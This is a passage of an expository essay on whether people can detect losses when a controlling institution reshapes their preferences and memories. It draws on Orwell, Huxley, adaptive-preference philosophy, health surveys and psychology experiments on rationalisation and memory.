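# Can people tell what they have lost when a controlling system shapes what they want?

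## What does it take to notice a loss?

People learn much of what they want, believe and remember from the institutions around them. Teachers show children which language is worth speaking well, and editors decide which events a town will remember in ten years. Most of this influence is ordinary, and nobody could grow up without it. It becomes a problem when one institution has enough influence to change what a whole population wants or remembers. We usually find out whether a change has harmed people by asking them, but this kind of change may also have altered their answers. Philosophers, psychologists and scholars of authoritarian rule have worked on parts of this problem, and two novelists described it before most of them did.

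A *controlling system* is a state, organisation, platform or AI system that can alter a population's options, information and habits, and through them its preferences, beliefs or memories. A system with this capacity counts whether or not anyone planned it or meant harm. Examples include a government that closes every newspaper but its own, a social media company that replaces the full list of friends' posts with its own selection and does not let users switch back, and a religious settlement whose elders forbid members to write to relatives who have left.

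A *valued good* is a practice, relationship, freedom, skill or condition that people had reason to value when they had it, such as reading a newspaper whose editor disagrees with the minister, knowing what one's friends are doing, or keeping in touch with a brother. A *loss* is the disappearance of such a good, and it is *unnoticed* if the people affected do not recognise it as a loss. The definition says "had reason to value" because if something were a good only while people cared about it, then once a system stopped them caring, losing it would no longer count as a loss, and unnoticed losses would be impossible by definition. A change that involves a loss can still be worthwhile overall. Someone who moves from a village to a city may lose neighbours, gain a doctor and be right to go.

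Research in the sociology of law describes how people come to notice that something has harmed them. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981) tried to explain why so few injuries become legal disputes. A person has to see that an experience was injurious (naming), then hold somebody responsible (blaming), then ask them for a remedy (claiming). Most cases drop out early, and naming may be the step that matters most. For example, shipyard workers who installed insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years in the job. Only when they stopped taking it for granted did the condition, asbestosis, become an acknowledged lung disease with claims for compensation. Other people can also keep someone from seeing an injury. Felstiner and colleagues imagine a population downwind of a nuclear test site, some of whom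 have cancer without knowing it, and suggest looking at whether those responsible for the radiation manipulated the information.

Felstiner and colleagues count as injurious any experience that the person who has it disvalues. This definition works well enough for damaged lungs, since hardly anyone comes to like being short of breath. But it misses any injury that a controlling system has led people to stop disvaluing.

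To notice a loss, people need a *baseline*, an earlier state, remembered or recorded, to compare with the present. They need a *standard*, the preferences or values by which they judge one state of affairs better or worse than another. They need a concept of the thing lost, or they cannot pick it out from everything else that has changed. They also need the freedom to say what they have noticed. A person can notice a loss and keep quiet, but a population finds out what its members have noticed only if they talk, and someone who never hears anybody agree may begin to doubt what they saw.

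Any one of these can be missing while the others are present, as with four invented workers at the shipyard. The first started at fourteen among men who all wheezed, so he has no baseline and supposes that this is how forty feels. The second remembers running upstairs at twenty and knows he no longer can, but his standard has changed, and he now values his cough as the mark of a proper insulator. The third remembers and minds, but he lacks the concept of a disease caused by dust, so he blames his age. The fourth knows exactly what is wrong with him, but his foreman sacks anyone who mentions it. The four look alike from outside because none of them complains, but they would need quite different help. The first man would learn something from a chart of normal lung capacity, but it would make no difference to the second, who is proud of his cough.

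### The old man in the pub

In Orwell's *1984* (1949), Winston Smith, a minor official in a one-party state, wants to know whether life was better before the Revolution. The Party claims that 40 per cent of adult proles, the working-class majority, can now read, up from 15 per cent before the Revolution, and that infant mortality has fallen from 300 per thousand to 160. Winston can check neither the old figures nor the new ones, and he likens the problem to one equation with two unknowns. He feels that the cold rooms and bad food are intolerable, and he infers that things must once have been different. This inference is weak because cold and hunger are unpleasant even to people who have never known anything else. His disgust is good evidence that he has a standard, but hardly any evidence about the past.

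Winston follows a very old man, who was already middle-aged when the Revolution came, into a pub. The old man is quarrelling with the barman, who has never heard of a pint and serves only litres and half-litres. Winston buys him a drink and asks whether people had more freedom in the old days, and whether the rich treated him as an inferior. The old man recalls a top hat he hired for a funeral, a speaker in Hyde Park who used the word "lackeys", and a drunken young gentleman who shoved him one Boat Race night. When Winston asks whether he would rather live in 1925 or now, he talks about his bladder and his relief at no longer bothering with women. Winston gives up. He concludes that the few survivors cannot compare one age with another and that, because the written records have been falsified too, nobody will ever be able to test the Party's claim to have improved life.

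The scene lacks a baseline, an earlier state to measure the present against, which is what Orwell means here by "standard". The old man does have a standard in the other sense, because he can judge what suits him. He says that the beer used to be better and cheaper, and that half a litre does not satisfy him and a whole one is too much. He is also free enough to talk, since the room has no telescreen (the device through which the police watch people) and the Party mostly leaves proles alone. He even notices the loss of the pint, which the barman cannot notice because he doesn't know what a pint is. But the old man remembers too little to picture how people in general lived and were treated, and when Winston asks him to compare two societies, he compares being young with being old.

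Missing concepts may be part of the explanation. Orwell writes that the proles, lacking general ideas, could focus their discontent only on petty grievances, and a man with a firmer idea of political liberty might have sorted his memories more usefully. But Winston has the general ideas and cannot answer the question either, which is why he went into the pub to ask.

Other episodes in the novel isolate the requirements more clearly. The government announces a cut in the chocolate ration from thirty grammes a week to twenty. A day later the telescreen reports crowds thanking Big Brother for *raising* it to twenty, and Winston's colleagues accept this. They are pleased because they still want more chocolate, so their standard has not changed. They have lost only the earlier figure of thirty. Winston also comes across a press photograph which proves that three executed men had confessed to a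 treason they could not have committed. He sees at once what it means, but some ten minutes later he drops it down a disposal chute because there is nobody to whom he could safely show it. Only the freedom to speak is missing here, yet years afterwards he still wonders whether he is a lunatic, a lunatic being perhaps just a minority of one. Newspeak, the official language, is meant to remove the concepts people would need to notice a loss. Someone who grew up speaking only Newspeak would not know that "equal" had ever had a political meaning.

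### A society with nothing to miss

The standard fails in Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932). The World State grows its citizens in bottles, conditions them to like the work they will do, and hands out a pleasant drug called soma. Mustapha Mond, one of its ten or so rulers, explains the arrangement to John, an outsider who grew up on a reservation reading Shakespeare. Mond tells him that people get what they want and never want what they cannot get. (Philosophers call a preference that has changed because the options changed an *adaptive preference*, though here the rulers cause the change deliberately.) John asks why the citizens may not see *Othello*. Mond replies that it is old, and that beautiful old things would draw people away from the new ones. He readily agrees that *Othello* is better than the "feelies", the films with added touch that have replaced it, but says the state gave up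 high art for the sake of stability.

In Huxley's next chapter, Mond unlocks a safe of forbidden religious books and reads John a passage about how faith compensates the old for all they have lost. He comments that "there aren't any losses for us to compensate". When John insists that a life of easy pleasure has degraded people, Mond answers that one could call them degraded only by "some other standard than ours".

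Mond seems to contradict himself, having just admitted that the State gave up high art. The two remarks are consistent if he is using two standards. He acquired one as a young physicist with a taste for truth, and by that standard the State gave up something good in exchange for stability. He admits that he sometimes regrets the science. Conditioning has given nearly everybody else the other standard, by which nothing has been lost. Mond can notice the loss because he still has everything he needs to notice it: the old books, the ability to understand them, a liking for what they contain, and a position that lets him make the laws and break them.

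Ordinary citizens of the World State have no access to history either, so they also lack a baseline, and Mond doubts that anyone could understand *Othello* if they saw it. The lack of a standard is still the deeper failure, because the historical record would not give them one. Huxley more or less tests this in a scene that Farrell (2023) recounts in *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness*. John reads from *Romeo and Juliet* to Helmholtz Watson, who writes slogans for the State. Helmholtz thinks the phrasing is superb, but he cannot stop laughing at the mothers and fathers. An honest newspaper archive would have settled a good deal for Winston, but people in the World State would find the same archive funny or indecent.

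Asking the citizens whether they are content would not help. Mond reports that when the State put the whole of Ireland on a four-hour working day, there was unrest and people took much more soma, so the rulers kept the longer hours out of kindness. But this test measured the contentment of people whom the State had conditioned for a different life, so a bad result could as easily be evidence against the conditioning as against the leisure.

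The conditioning in Brave New World is not perfect. Farrell describes a population that is almost universally content, with a few partial exceptions. Helmholtz has a queer feeling that there is something important he could write, but no idea what it is, which suggests that he retains a trace of another standard and has no concept for it. Bernard Marx, who is eight centimetres too short for his caste, is openly dissatisfied, but Farrell traces his rebelliousness entirely to the sense of inferiority this gives him. Both books are fiction and cannot show that any real government has done this, but they do show that a true record would be enough to reveal a loss in one kind of case and useless in another.

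### How much a complaint proves

Bernard's frequent complaints are poor evidence about the World State, and real people's complaints have the same weakness. Better-off consumers are more dissatisfied with what they buy, and Felstiner and colleagues suggest this may be because they expect more, not because the goods are worse. The researchers also stress that only a small fraction of injuries ever lead to a dispute. An observer therefore has to allow for complaints that don't reflect a loss and for losses that nobody complains about.

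As an illustration, with made-up numbers, take a hundred communities of which thirty have really lost some valued good, so that the prior chance of a loss is 30%. People complain in 80% of the communities with a loss and in 20% of those without. That makes 24 justified complaints and 14 unjustified ones. Given a complaint, the chance of a real loss is

0.30 × 0.80 / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%.

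Six of the 62 silent communities have suffered a loss, so silence lowers the chance that a community has suffered one to 6 / 62, or about 10%. Under these conditions, it makes sense to listen for complaints and to be somewhat reassured when there are none.

A controlling system could make complaints equally common whether or not there is a loss. It might punish complainers until people speak up in only 20% of the communities with a loss. Six of those 30 communities then complain, along with 14 of the other 70, so 6 of the 20 complaining communities, or 30%, have suffered a loss. So have 24 of the 80 silent ones, which is also 30%. Stirring up grievances until 80% of the communities without a loss complain as well would have the same effect. In both cases, the observer's estimate stays at the 30% they started from, whether a community complains or not. The greater danger is that an observer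 who doesn't know about the interference will keep using the old rates and conclude that a silent community has a 10% chance of loss, when the right figure is 30%.

Interference that only partly suppresses complaints about a loss makes both complaints and silence weaker evidence. If the complaint rate in communities with a loss falls from 80% to 40%, a complaint raises the chance of a loss only to 46%, and silence lowers it only to 24%. If the rate falls to 5%, below the rate of unjustified complaint, the evidence reverses, so a complaint lowers the chance of a loss to about 10% and silence raises it slightly, to 34%.

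Silence can also be weak evidence that nothing was lost even when there is no manipulation. Suppose people seldom complain about anything, so that 8% complain when they have lost something and 2% complain when they haven't. A complaint is still four times as likely where there is a loss, and it still raises the chance of one from 30% to 63%, but silence lowers it only to 29%. According to Felstiner and colleagues, few injuries ever surface, so these rates are probably closer to ordinary life than 80% and 20%.

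If any of the four requirements fails, the number of justified complaints falls. People may forget the baseline, their standard may move, or fear may lead them to *preference falsification*, stating in public a preference other than the one they privately hold. An observer who suspects any of these needs an *independent check*, a source of evidence about the loss that the controlling system did not shape.

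## Do people stop wanting and missing what they can no longer have?

The shipyard worker who has grown proud of his cough never decided to value it. In much the same way, Aesop's fox called some grapes sour and stopped wanting them because he could not reach them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster, a Norwegian philosopher and social theorist, used the fable to build a theory of such changes, and most later work on adaptive preferences starts from that book.

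Elster was arguing against the idea that a society should simply give people what they want. In an essay published the year before, also called *Sour grapes*, he asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of what is just if those wants have already adjusted to what people can get. A landowner who fences off a vineyard can't defend the fence as harmless by pointing out that the fox thinks the grapes are sour, since the fox thinks so only because he can't reach them.

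Elster says this kind of change happens "behind the back" of the person, a phrase that Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, treats as one clue to what Elster means. Elster contrasted it with *character planning*, in which people recognise that their options are limited and deliberately cultivate wants they can satisfy. For example, two concert pianists might each lose the use of a hand. One grieves, takes on pupils and works at enjoying teaching. After a year or so, the other finds concerts rather vulgar and believes he always did. Elster mentioned two differences that might help an observer tell such cases apart. Unconscious adaptation tends to change preferences more than the new limits require, and it usually makes people think less of what they can't have, whereas character planning makes them think more of what they still can. The second pianist's preferences have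 changed more than his injury requires, because he could still attend concerts as a listener.

Neither difference holds in every case, and Colburn argues that Elster never found a clean way to separate the two processes. Calling one of them unconscious isn't enough, because hunger and tiredness also arise unconsciously and nobody thinks a desire for supper is suspect. Colburn instead asks whether the influence on a preference has to stay hidden from the person, which bears on whether the preference is really her own. Wherever the boundary lies, unawareness affects whether people notice a loss. The teacher can say what she gave up because she had to think about it to give it up, whereas the man who scorns concerts would sincerely tell an interviewer that he has lost nothing.

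The pianist's other preferences may still reveal that his distaste for concerts is sour grapes. Bovens argued in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and that sour grapes does not. His idea, roughly, is that someone with sour grapes changes his preference for one thing without rethinking the general reasons behind it. The pianist may still envy people who have an audience and think recordings a poor substitute, neither of which fits well with finding concerts vulgar. A friend could point this out to him. But if the pianist gradually gives up those preferences too, the inconsistency will disappear, and he will have a coherent outlook in which concerts have no place.

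Many people who have stopped asking for something still want it. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, distinguishes five psychological changes that other writers tend to treat as one, and in three of them the person still has the original wish. Suppose a government bars women from university, and five women stop applying. The first still longs to study but has come to believe that it would be wrong. The second still longs to study but has learned that nothing she does makes any difference, or that her wishes do not count, which Breakey calls resignation. The third has let the wish go because it only made her miserable, but she thinks no worse of universities. Breakey calls this Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans who recommended it. The fourth has persuaded herself that a degree is worthless, and Breakey reserves the term "sour grapes" for this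 case. The fifth dwells on how conceited students are and feels distaste whenever anyone mentions them, but underneath she still wants to go.

### Reopening the option

One way to find out whether people still want something is to offer it again. Elster distinguished adaptation from learning by whether a preference reverses when circumstances do. Someone who moves from the country to a city and comes to prefer it may have learned what cities have to offer, or may have got used to living in one. If she moves back and soon prefers the country again, her preference had adapted to where she lived, but if she still prefers the city, she probably learned something. Breakey thinks reversal is quick in many of Elster's cases because the desire never left. When a lover or promotion they had scorned becomes available after all, people drop their scorn and admit they always wanted it.

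A desire that returns as soon as people can act on it suggests that they had lost more than they said. If the desire does not return, the result is much harder to interpret. Suppose the elders of a religious settlement forbid members to write to relatives who have left, then lift the ban after twenty years. Some members post a letter that week. A woman who does not write to her brother may never have liked him. She may also have adapted so long ago that not writing is now a fixed habit, or she may suspect a trap, or feel ashamed of twenty years' silence. Her children never met their uncle, so they have no earlier wish to write to him that lifting the ban could revive.

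The test also fails when people have lost the ability to enjoy the thing. If a government bans a choir for thirty years and then lifts the ban, the surviving singers may have lost their voices, and there may be nobody under forty who can read the parts. The singers might well have little interest in performing together again, although they have lost a great deal.

A returning desire can also mislead. People often queue for something in the week it becomes legal, even if they had never much wanted it. The controlling system also usually decides whether to run the test. It can offer a freedom to people it has already taught not to enjoy it, as the rulers in *Brave New World* did with the four-hour working day.

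### Getting used to very little

Elster's fox once wanted the grapes, but the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have written more about people who never had much. Both judge a life by what the person is able to do and be, which philosophers call the capability approach. They distrust satisfaction as a measure because deprived people may have learned to expect little.

*Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen, 1987) examines how families divide food, medical care and work. Sen argues that deprived people may not know that things could change, or may have given up hope that they will. It makes sense for them to limit their desires to what looks feasible, since this saves them from disappointment, and to take pleasure in small mercies. They may even come to accept the unequal order as legitimate and help to keep it going. Other writers had observed that a typical rural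 Indian woman, asked about her own welfare, would find the question unintelligible or would answer about her family's welfare instead. Some of them concluded that the idea of personal welfare did not apply in such a society. Sen rejected this, partly because political movements and paid work can change how women see their own interests, and partly because whether a woman is undernourished does not depend on her having a view about it.

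Sen also had evidence that did not depend on anyone's view. Europe and North America had about 106 women for every 100 men, while the poorer countries together had only 97. He calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio of women to men had matched Africa's. These ratios show that families and institutions were failing women on a huge scale, including in places where few women complained, though they don't show what any particular woman wanted.

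In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes women she met in India. Vasanti stayed for years with an abusive husband. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. She later left him, and now helps other battered women go to the police. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln, where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. She did not protest, because she thought this was how things were and would remain. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, they had apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they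 replied in chorus that they were cleaner now.

These three cases differ. Vasanti hated the abuse all along but lacked the idea that she had rights and that her husband was violating them, so she resembles the insulator who blamed his age for his breathlessness. Breakey classes Vasanti as resigned and says that she never came to prefer what was happening to her. Jayamma seems to have understood her pay and seen no point in minding. The women in Andhra Pradesh come closest to an unnoticed deprivation, since Nussbaum says that they knew no other way to live. But they may always have wanted to be healthy and not known that the water was making that harder, in which case the programme told them how to get something they already wanted.

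The philosopher Harriet Baber raises this objection in *Adaptive Preferences* (2007). If a woman takes the best of several bad options, her choice shows only that she prefers it to the others, not that she prefers it to a decent wage or a peaceful home, which nobody has offered her. Baber thinks most supposed victims of adaptive preference would take the better option at once, and that they lack good options rather than having distorted desires. If Baber is right, deprived people notice more than Sen and Nussbaum suggest, and outsiders mistake their realism for contentment. The objection has less force against Sen's claim about legitimacy, because a woman can want a larger share of the food and still believe her husband deserves it more. She would then not describe her hunger as something anyone had done to her.

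Serene Khader, who has written about women in development projects, keeps the idea of an adaptive preference but makes it harder to apply. Her definition, which Robeyns quotes in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, is a preference that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under conditions bad for that flourishing, and that we do not think the person would have formed under better conditions. Khader also lists mistakes that observers make. They mistake a lack of money or power for a psychological problem, miss the trade-offs people make between goods, and fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. On her account, people usually adapt in some parts of their lives and not in others, sometimes strategically. A woman might accept eating last because she needs her in-laws' goodwill, and use that goodwill to keep her daughter in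 school. An interviewer who asked her only about meals would misjudge what she wants.

It is still unclear how common adaptive preferences are. Robeyns cites a study in which Tania Burchardt followed British people born in 1970 and found that their aspirations varied with their social and economic background. Even among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, those with a history of deprivation chose differently from the rest. This fits adaptation, but some of them may have wanted to stay and decided that their family needed a wage. David Clark reviewed work on poor countries and thought the available evidence gave the adaptation argument only limited support.

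### Widows, widowers and the sick of Kerala

Sen's best-known evidence comes from health surveys. *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal, 1949) describes a survey carried out around Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only about one in forty widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in rural Bengal. Sen took this to show that the widows had learned to ignore their own condition.

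Sen's explanation is not the only one that could account for such a large gap. A widow who depended on relatives for her meals had good reason not to describe herself as a burden to a stranger. If she hid her illness for that reason, she would have known how ill she felt, and her answer would be preference falsification or something close to it. We can't tell from the answers alone whether a woman didn't notice her illness or chose not to report it, and the comparison did not include a medical examination of the same people.

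Sen (2002) later compared whole Indian states in *Health*, warning doctors that reported illness can be extremely misleading. Kerala, in the south, had very high literacy and a life expectancy of about 74, yet its people reported more illness than those of any other state. In Bihar, where lives were much shorter and schools and clinics were scarce, people reported far less. Surveys show the same pattern over time. According to *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants*, reported illness in Kerala rose from 112 per 1,000 people in 1995 to 294 in 2018, while the national rate rose from 56 to 79. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (2017) also puts Kerala well above the national average, and Bihar far below it, in survey after survey.

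The contrast shows that a government would be foolish to close Bihar's clinics just because few people there feel ill. It is weaker evidence of adaptation, because some of Kerala's extra illness is probably real. People who live longer have more years in which to suffer from arthritis and other diseases of old age, and good hospitals keep alive patients who would have died elsewhere. People who see a doctor also learn what illnesses they have. A villager in Bihar who thinks her breathlessness is tiredness may lack a diagnosis rather than have low standards for her health.

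If disadvantage dulls people's sense of their own illness, the least educated might be expected to report less of it. In *Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?*, Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) tested this within India and found that uneducated people reported more illness than the most educated. This counts against the view that the poor hardly notice being ill, though they might still under-report it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 of every 100 uneducated people are ill and half of those say so, while 16 of every 100 graduates are ill and three quarters say so. A survey would then record 20 cases among the uneducated and 12 among the graduates. It would correctly show that the uneducated are sicker, but it would miss half of their illness.

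To measure under-reporting directly, researchers need a second source of evidence about the same people. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared what people said with the results of diagnostic tests and found that self-reports substantially understated both hypertension and lung disease. But high blood pressure often has no symptoms, so even educated people with good lives would miss it. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, come closer to Sen's claim. They used a national survey from 1995–96 that recorded both how older people rated their health and more objective signs of disability and illness. After accounting for those signs, they found that the region where a woman lived generally had a significant effect on how she perceived her health. Something about where women live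 seems to change the standard they judge their health by, or at least how they describe it.

### Certain and uncertain restrictions

Surveys of this kind compare people who differ in many ways. In an experiment, psychologists can change only a restriction, or people's belief in it. Just before the American presidential election of 2000, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave people different accounts of how likely George W. Bush or Al Gore was to win, and asked how desirable each presidency would be (*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, 2002). Republicans and Democrats both rated a candidate's victory as more desirable when they thought it more likely, even if they opposed him, but people with no party did not. In a second study, students rated a change in tuition fees, even a rise, as more desirable when it was more likely, but only if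 the change was large. People therefore seem to adjust most when they have something at stake, so important losses may not be the easiest to notice.

But older research on what psychologists call reactance found that people who lose a freedom often want it more. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons suggested that the response depends on whether the restriction is certain. Some participants read that a new rule, such as a lower speed limit, would definitely come into force. Others read that it almost certainly would, but that there was a small chance it would not. A control group learned of no such decision. Compared with the control group, people who thought the rule was certain liked it more and cared less about the freedom it took away, while people who thought it might not come into force liked it less and valued the freedom more.

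A government that wants a quiet population should therefore make its restrictions look final. Announcing that a restriction is open to review invites resistance, whereas people may say they never minded the same restriction if it has no review date. The result also complicates Elster's test. When a regime hints that it might reopen the border, people may want to travel more than they did before it closed, so their renewed desire can make the original loss look larger than it was. Laurin and her colleagues could correct for this because they had a control group, but a country has no comparable population that never heard the announcement.

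Laurin then looked for the effect outside the laboratory. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) compared attitudes in the days just before and just after a change took effect. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favorably once it was in force, and Americans viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favorably once he had taken office. Learning is an unlikely explanation, because people had known for months what was coming and hardly anyone could have learned much about the merits of a bottle ban in its first days. In Ontario, which had banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers questioned after the ban recalled having done less of their smoking in those places than smokers questioned just before it had reported. They seem to have made the ban easier to bear by playing down, in memory, how much it took from them.

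The measured changes were small and the restrictions mild. A person who rates a bottle ban slightly more favorably in its first week may complain about it again by the second, or may still buy bottled water in the next town. None of these studies followed people long enough to show whether a desire disappears. They do show that attitudes can begin to shift very early, without propaganda, as soon as people consider a restriction settled.

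### Feeling worse without knowing why

People can become happy again while still wanting what they have lost. *Hedonic adaptation* is the return of felt happiness towards its earlier level after a change in circumstances. Researchers study it with panel surveys, in which interviewers ask the same people every year how satisfied they are with their lives.

How far people recover depends on what has happened to them. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Andrew Clark, Ed Diener and colleagues (2008) used twenty years of German data and found that after widowhood, divorce and several other events, satisfaction returned to a level they could not distinguish from the earlier one. Unemployment was the exception, as men who stayed out of work showed little sign of getting used to it. An earlier German study by Richard Lucas and others found that people who lost a job did not fully recover their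 former satisfaction even after they found another.

Researchers disagree about how much people adapt to disability. Lucas (2007), in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, followed people in Germany and Britain from before they became disabled until years afterwards, and found that their satisfaction fell considerably and recovered little. Oswald and Powdthavee (2008), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, also used British data, and estimated that people recovered about 30 to 50 per cent of the initial fall, depending on how severe the disability was. The two studies defined and modelled disability differently, which may explain much of the gap between their results. In both, people who became disabled remained less satisfied on average than before.

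People whose satisfaction with life fully recovers after a loss can still know what they have lost. A widow may be as satisfied as she was ten years ago, but she knows that her husband is dead and may think about him every day. His death is still a loss after her satisfaction score recovers. The interviewer has asked only how she feels in general, which is a separate question from what she believes she has lost.

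The opposite case is more worrying for anyone trying to detect a loss. Someone may feel worse for years without knowing why, or be wrong about the cause. Suppose a man lost his job at forty, found another at forty-two, and has been a little less happy ever since. He may blame his marriage or his age. The researchers can trace the change to his job loss because they know when it happened and have his earlier answers, neither of which he is likely to have in mind when an interviewer asks him to rate his satisfaction. If he had instead drifted away from his friends over those years because a platform had stopped showing him their posts, the researchers would have no date to work from. They would see his satisfaction fall but, like him, would have to guess why.

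People's ratings of their lives are also hard to compare over time, because their standards can change. A man who rates his life seven out of ten before an accident and seven again five years later may have recovered, or he may now expect less from a life he would rate seven. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking more specific questions, about pain, sleep or how often he sees other people, because his idea of a good life affects those answers less.

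Adaptation seems to have limits. Breakey notes that people who are powerless over most of their lives tend to become helpless rather than content, and suggests that a failure to adapt may reveal a need and not just a want. The men in the German panel who never got used to unemployment fit this suggestion. A controlling system that took away work, or control over daily life, would probably leave people measurably unhappy even if it had persuaded them that nothing was missing. It could more easily take away a newspaper or a choir without measurably affecting their happiness.

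### When adapting makes sense

Sensible people stop wanting things they can't have every day, though this can make their wants a poor guide to what they have lost. Nussbaum herself accepts that someone who wanted as a child to fly like a bird is better off for having got over it. Breakey adds that a wish that can't be satisfied brings disappointment and anxiety, and takes up time that could go into something else. The third woman barred from university, who gave up her wish without despising degrees, may have made the best of her life as it was.

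The philosopher Donald Bruckner goes further and argues that many adaptive preferences are entirely rational. Breakey reports that Bruckner considers such a preference rational if the person would endorse it after examining it, however she came to have it. Breakey gives the example of a woman whose parents coerced her into tennis as a child because they hoped to get rich, and who now loves the game. Banning her from playing would harm her, even if her parents were wrong to coerce her.

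Bruckner's test will identify some bad adaptations. A woman who gave up on university because her brother told her that study makes women infertile would not endorse her preference once she knew he was wrong. The test is much less useful when a controlling system has changed the values people use to reflect on their preferences. The citizens of Huxley's World State could examine their love of the feelies and still endorse it. Bruckner, though, was asking which preferences give a person reason to act, and a preference can give someone reason to act but still be poor evidence about what they have lost. Breakey makes a related point about other people's options. In a country that keeps women out of work, a woman may reasonably decide that a career is not for her. She has no good reason to conclude that her daughters should not have one, because her decision depended on circumstances that may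 not be theirs.

In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), Elizabeth Barnes considers disabled people who say they are glad to be as they are and would not choose to be otherwise. Philosophers have often set such statements aside as adaptation to misfortune. Barnes objects that they are assuming what they need to prove, because we would suspect these people of adapting only if we already believed that disability makes a life worse. The same reasoning would let a hostile society dismiss anyone in an unpopular minority who claimed to be happy.

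The panel studies do not prove her wrong. They measure what happens when people become disabled, and some of the fall in satisfaction may come from losing a job or a familiar routine, or from living in a building with stairs. Someone deaf from birth has no earlier satisfaction score to compare. To overrule people who say they are content, an observer needs some reason, independent of their contentment, to think their lives are going badly. Nussbaum had such a reason in Andhra Pradesh, where the women were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Knowing only that a contented man cannot hear does not give an observer such a reason.

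## Do people remember what they used to want?

The pianist who finds concerts vulgar also believes that he always did, so he has no reason to ask whether he has lost anything. If he remembered how much he had loved performing, he would know that his tastes had changed, and he might wonder why. The memory alone would not prove that he had lost anything, because people also give up old wants when they learn better.

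Memory is the only check on her present preferences that a person carries with her, so she still has whatever she can remember if a controlling system burns an archive or closes a newspaper. She can remember a baseline, such as how easily she once ran upstairs. She can also remember a standard she no longer applies, as when someone says "I used to mind about that". The shipyard worker who is proud of his cough has the first sort of memory but may lack the second, if he has forgotten that losing his breath used to frighten him. Psychologists have mostly tested the second sort by recording people's opinions, waiting for those opinions to change or changing them, and then asking people what they used to think.

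### Recalling an old opinion

George Goethals and Richard Reckman ran the classic experiment in 1973. They asked American high school students whether children should be bussed to achieve racial integration, and later put students who agreed with one another into small discussion groups. Each group also included someone working for the researchers, who argued strongly for the opposite view. The students tended to move towards that view. When the researchers then asked them to recall their original answers, their recollections were closer to their new opinions than to their old ones. For example, a student who had come to support bussing was likely to remember having been fairly sympathetic to it from the start.

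Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, found much the same with beliefs about spanking. At the start of a semester, American undergraduates rated from 1 to 9 their belief that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. The researchers invited back only those with a fairly firm view. Some weeks later, each student read about 1,900 words of research that either supported or contradicted their view, rated the belief again, and tried to circle the number they had originally chosen. In the averages below, 1 is the firmest form of a student's original view and 9 the firmest form of the opposite view.

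| Experiment and text | Original rating | Rating after reading | Original rating as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, text disagreed | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| First, text agreed | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Second, text disagreed | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Second, text agreed | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, students who read a text that disagreed with them changed their ratings by 1.79 points on average. But the original rating they recalled was only 0.44 points away from their new one, so they were aware of about a quarter of the change. The fraction was almost the same in the second experiment.

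Part of the error comes from how the researchers chose the students. They picked people with firm ratings, some of whom had probably circled a firmer number than they would have on another day, so later answers would drift towards the middle whatever anyone read. This drift might be about as large as the error among students whose text agreed with them. Those students recalled their views as too moderate by 0.42 points in both experiments, compared with 1.35 and 1.30 for the others, so most of the others' error remains unexplained.

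Students who remembered the text better did not recall their old beliefs more accurately. But few of the students had children, and a belief about whether spanking works differs from a want. Wolfe and Williams also cite a study by Cathy McFarland and Michael Ross, which found that people made similar errors when recalling something more personal, their satisfaction with someone they were dating.

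Panel studies can test memory over much longer periods and without anyone trying to change participants' opinions. Gregory Markus (1986) used an American panel whose members gave their views on political issues in 1973 and again in 1982. In the second survey they also tried to recall their 1973 answers, and on most issues their recollections followed their current views more closely than their original answers.

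People make a similar mistake about how they voted. In *Does ticket splitting decrease the accuracy*, Schoen (2011) reports that panel studies in several democracies found that many people, when asked about a past vote, name the party they support now. A researcher who relied on their answers would underestimate how often voters switch parties.

An old questionnaire is also an imperfect record of what someone thought. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) recount the political scientist Philip Converse's finding that people's answers to some survey questions varied almost at random from one interview to the next. If a man had no real opinion in 1973 and ticked a box just to finish the interview, his failure to recall that answer later doesn't mean he has forgotten what he thought. This explanation is less plausible for votes, because people usually have some idea of whom they prefer when they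 vote.

People can correctly say whether they have changed their minds only if they remember what they used to think. They sometimes sincerely report changes that did not happen, and sometimes miss changes that did. Wolfe and Williams discuss experiments in which people read arguments on both sides of a controversy and then said that their views had become more extreme. When researchers compared ratings from before and after the reading, they generally did not find that shift.

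### Working backwards from the present

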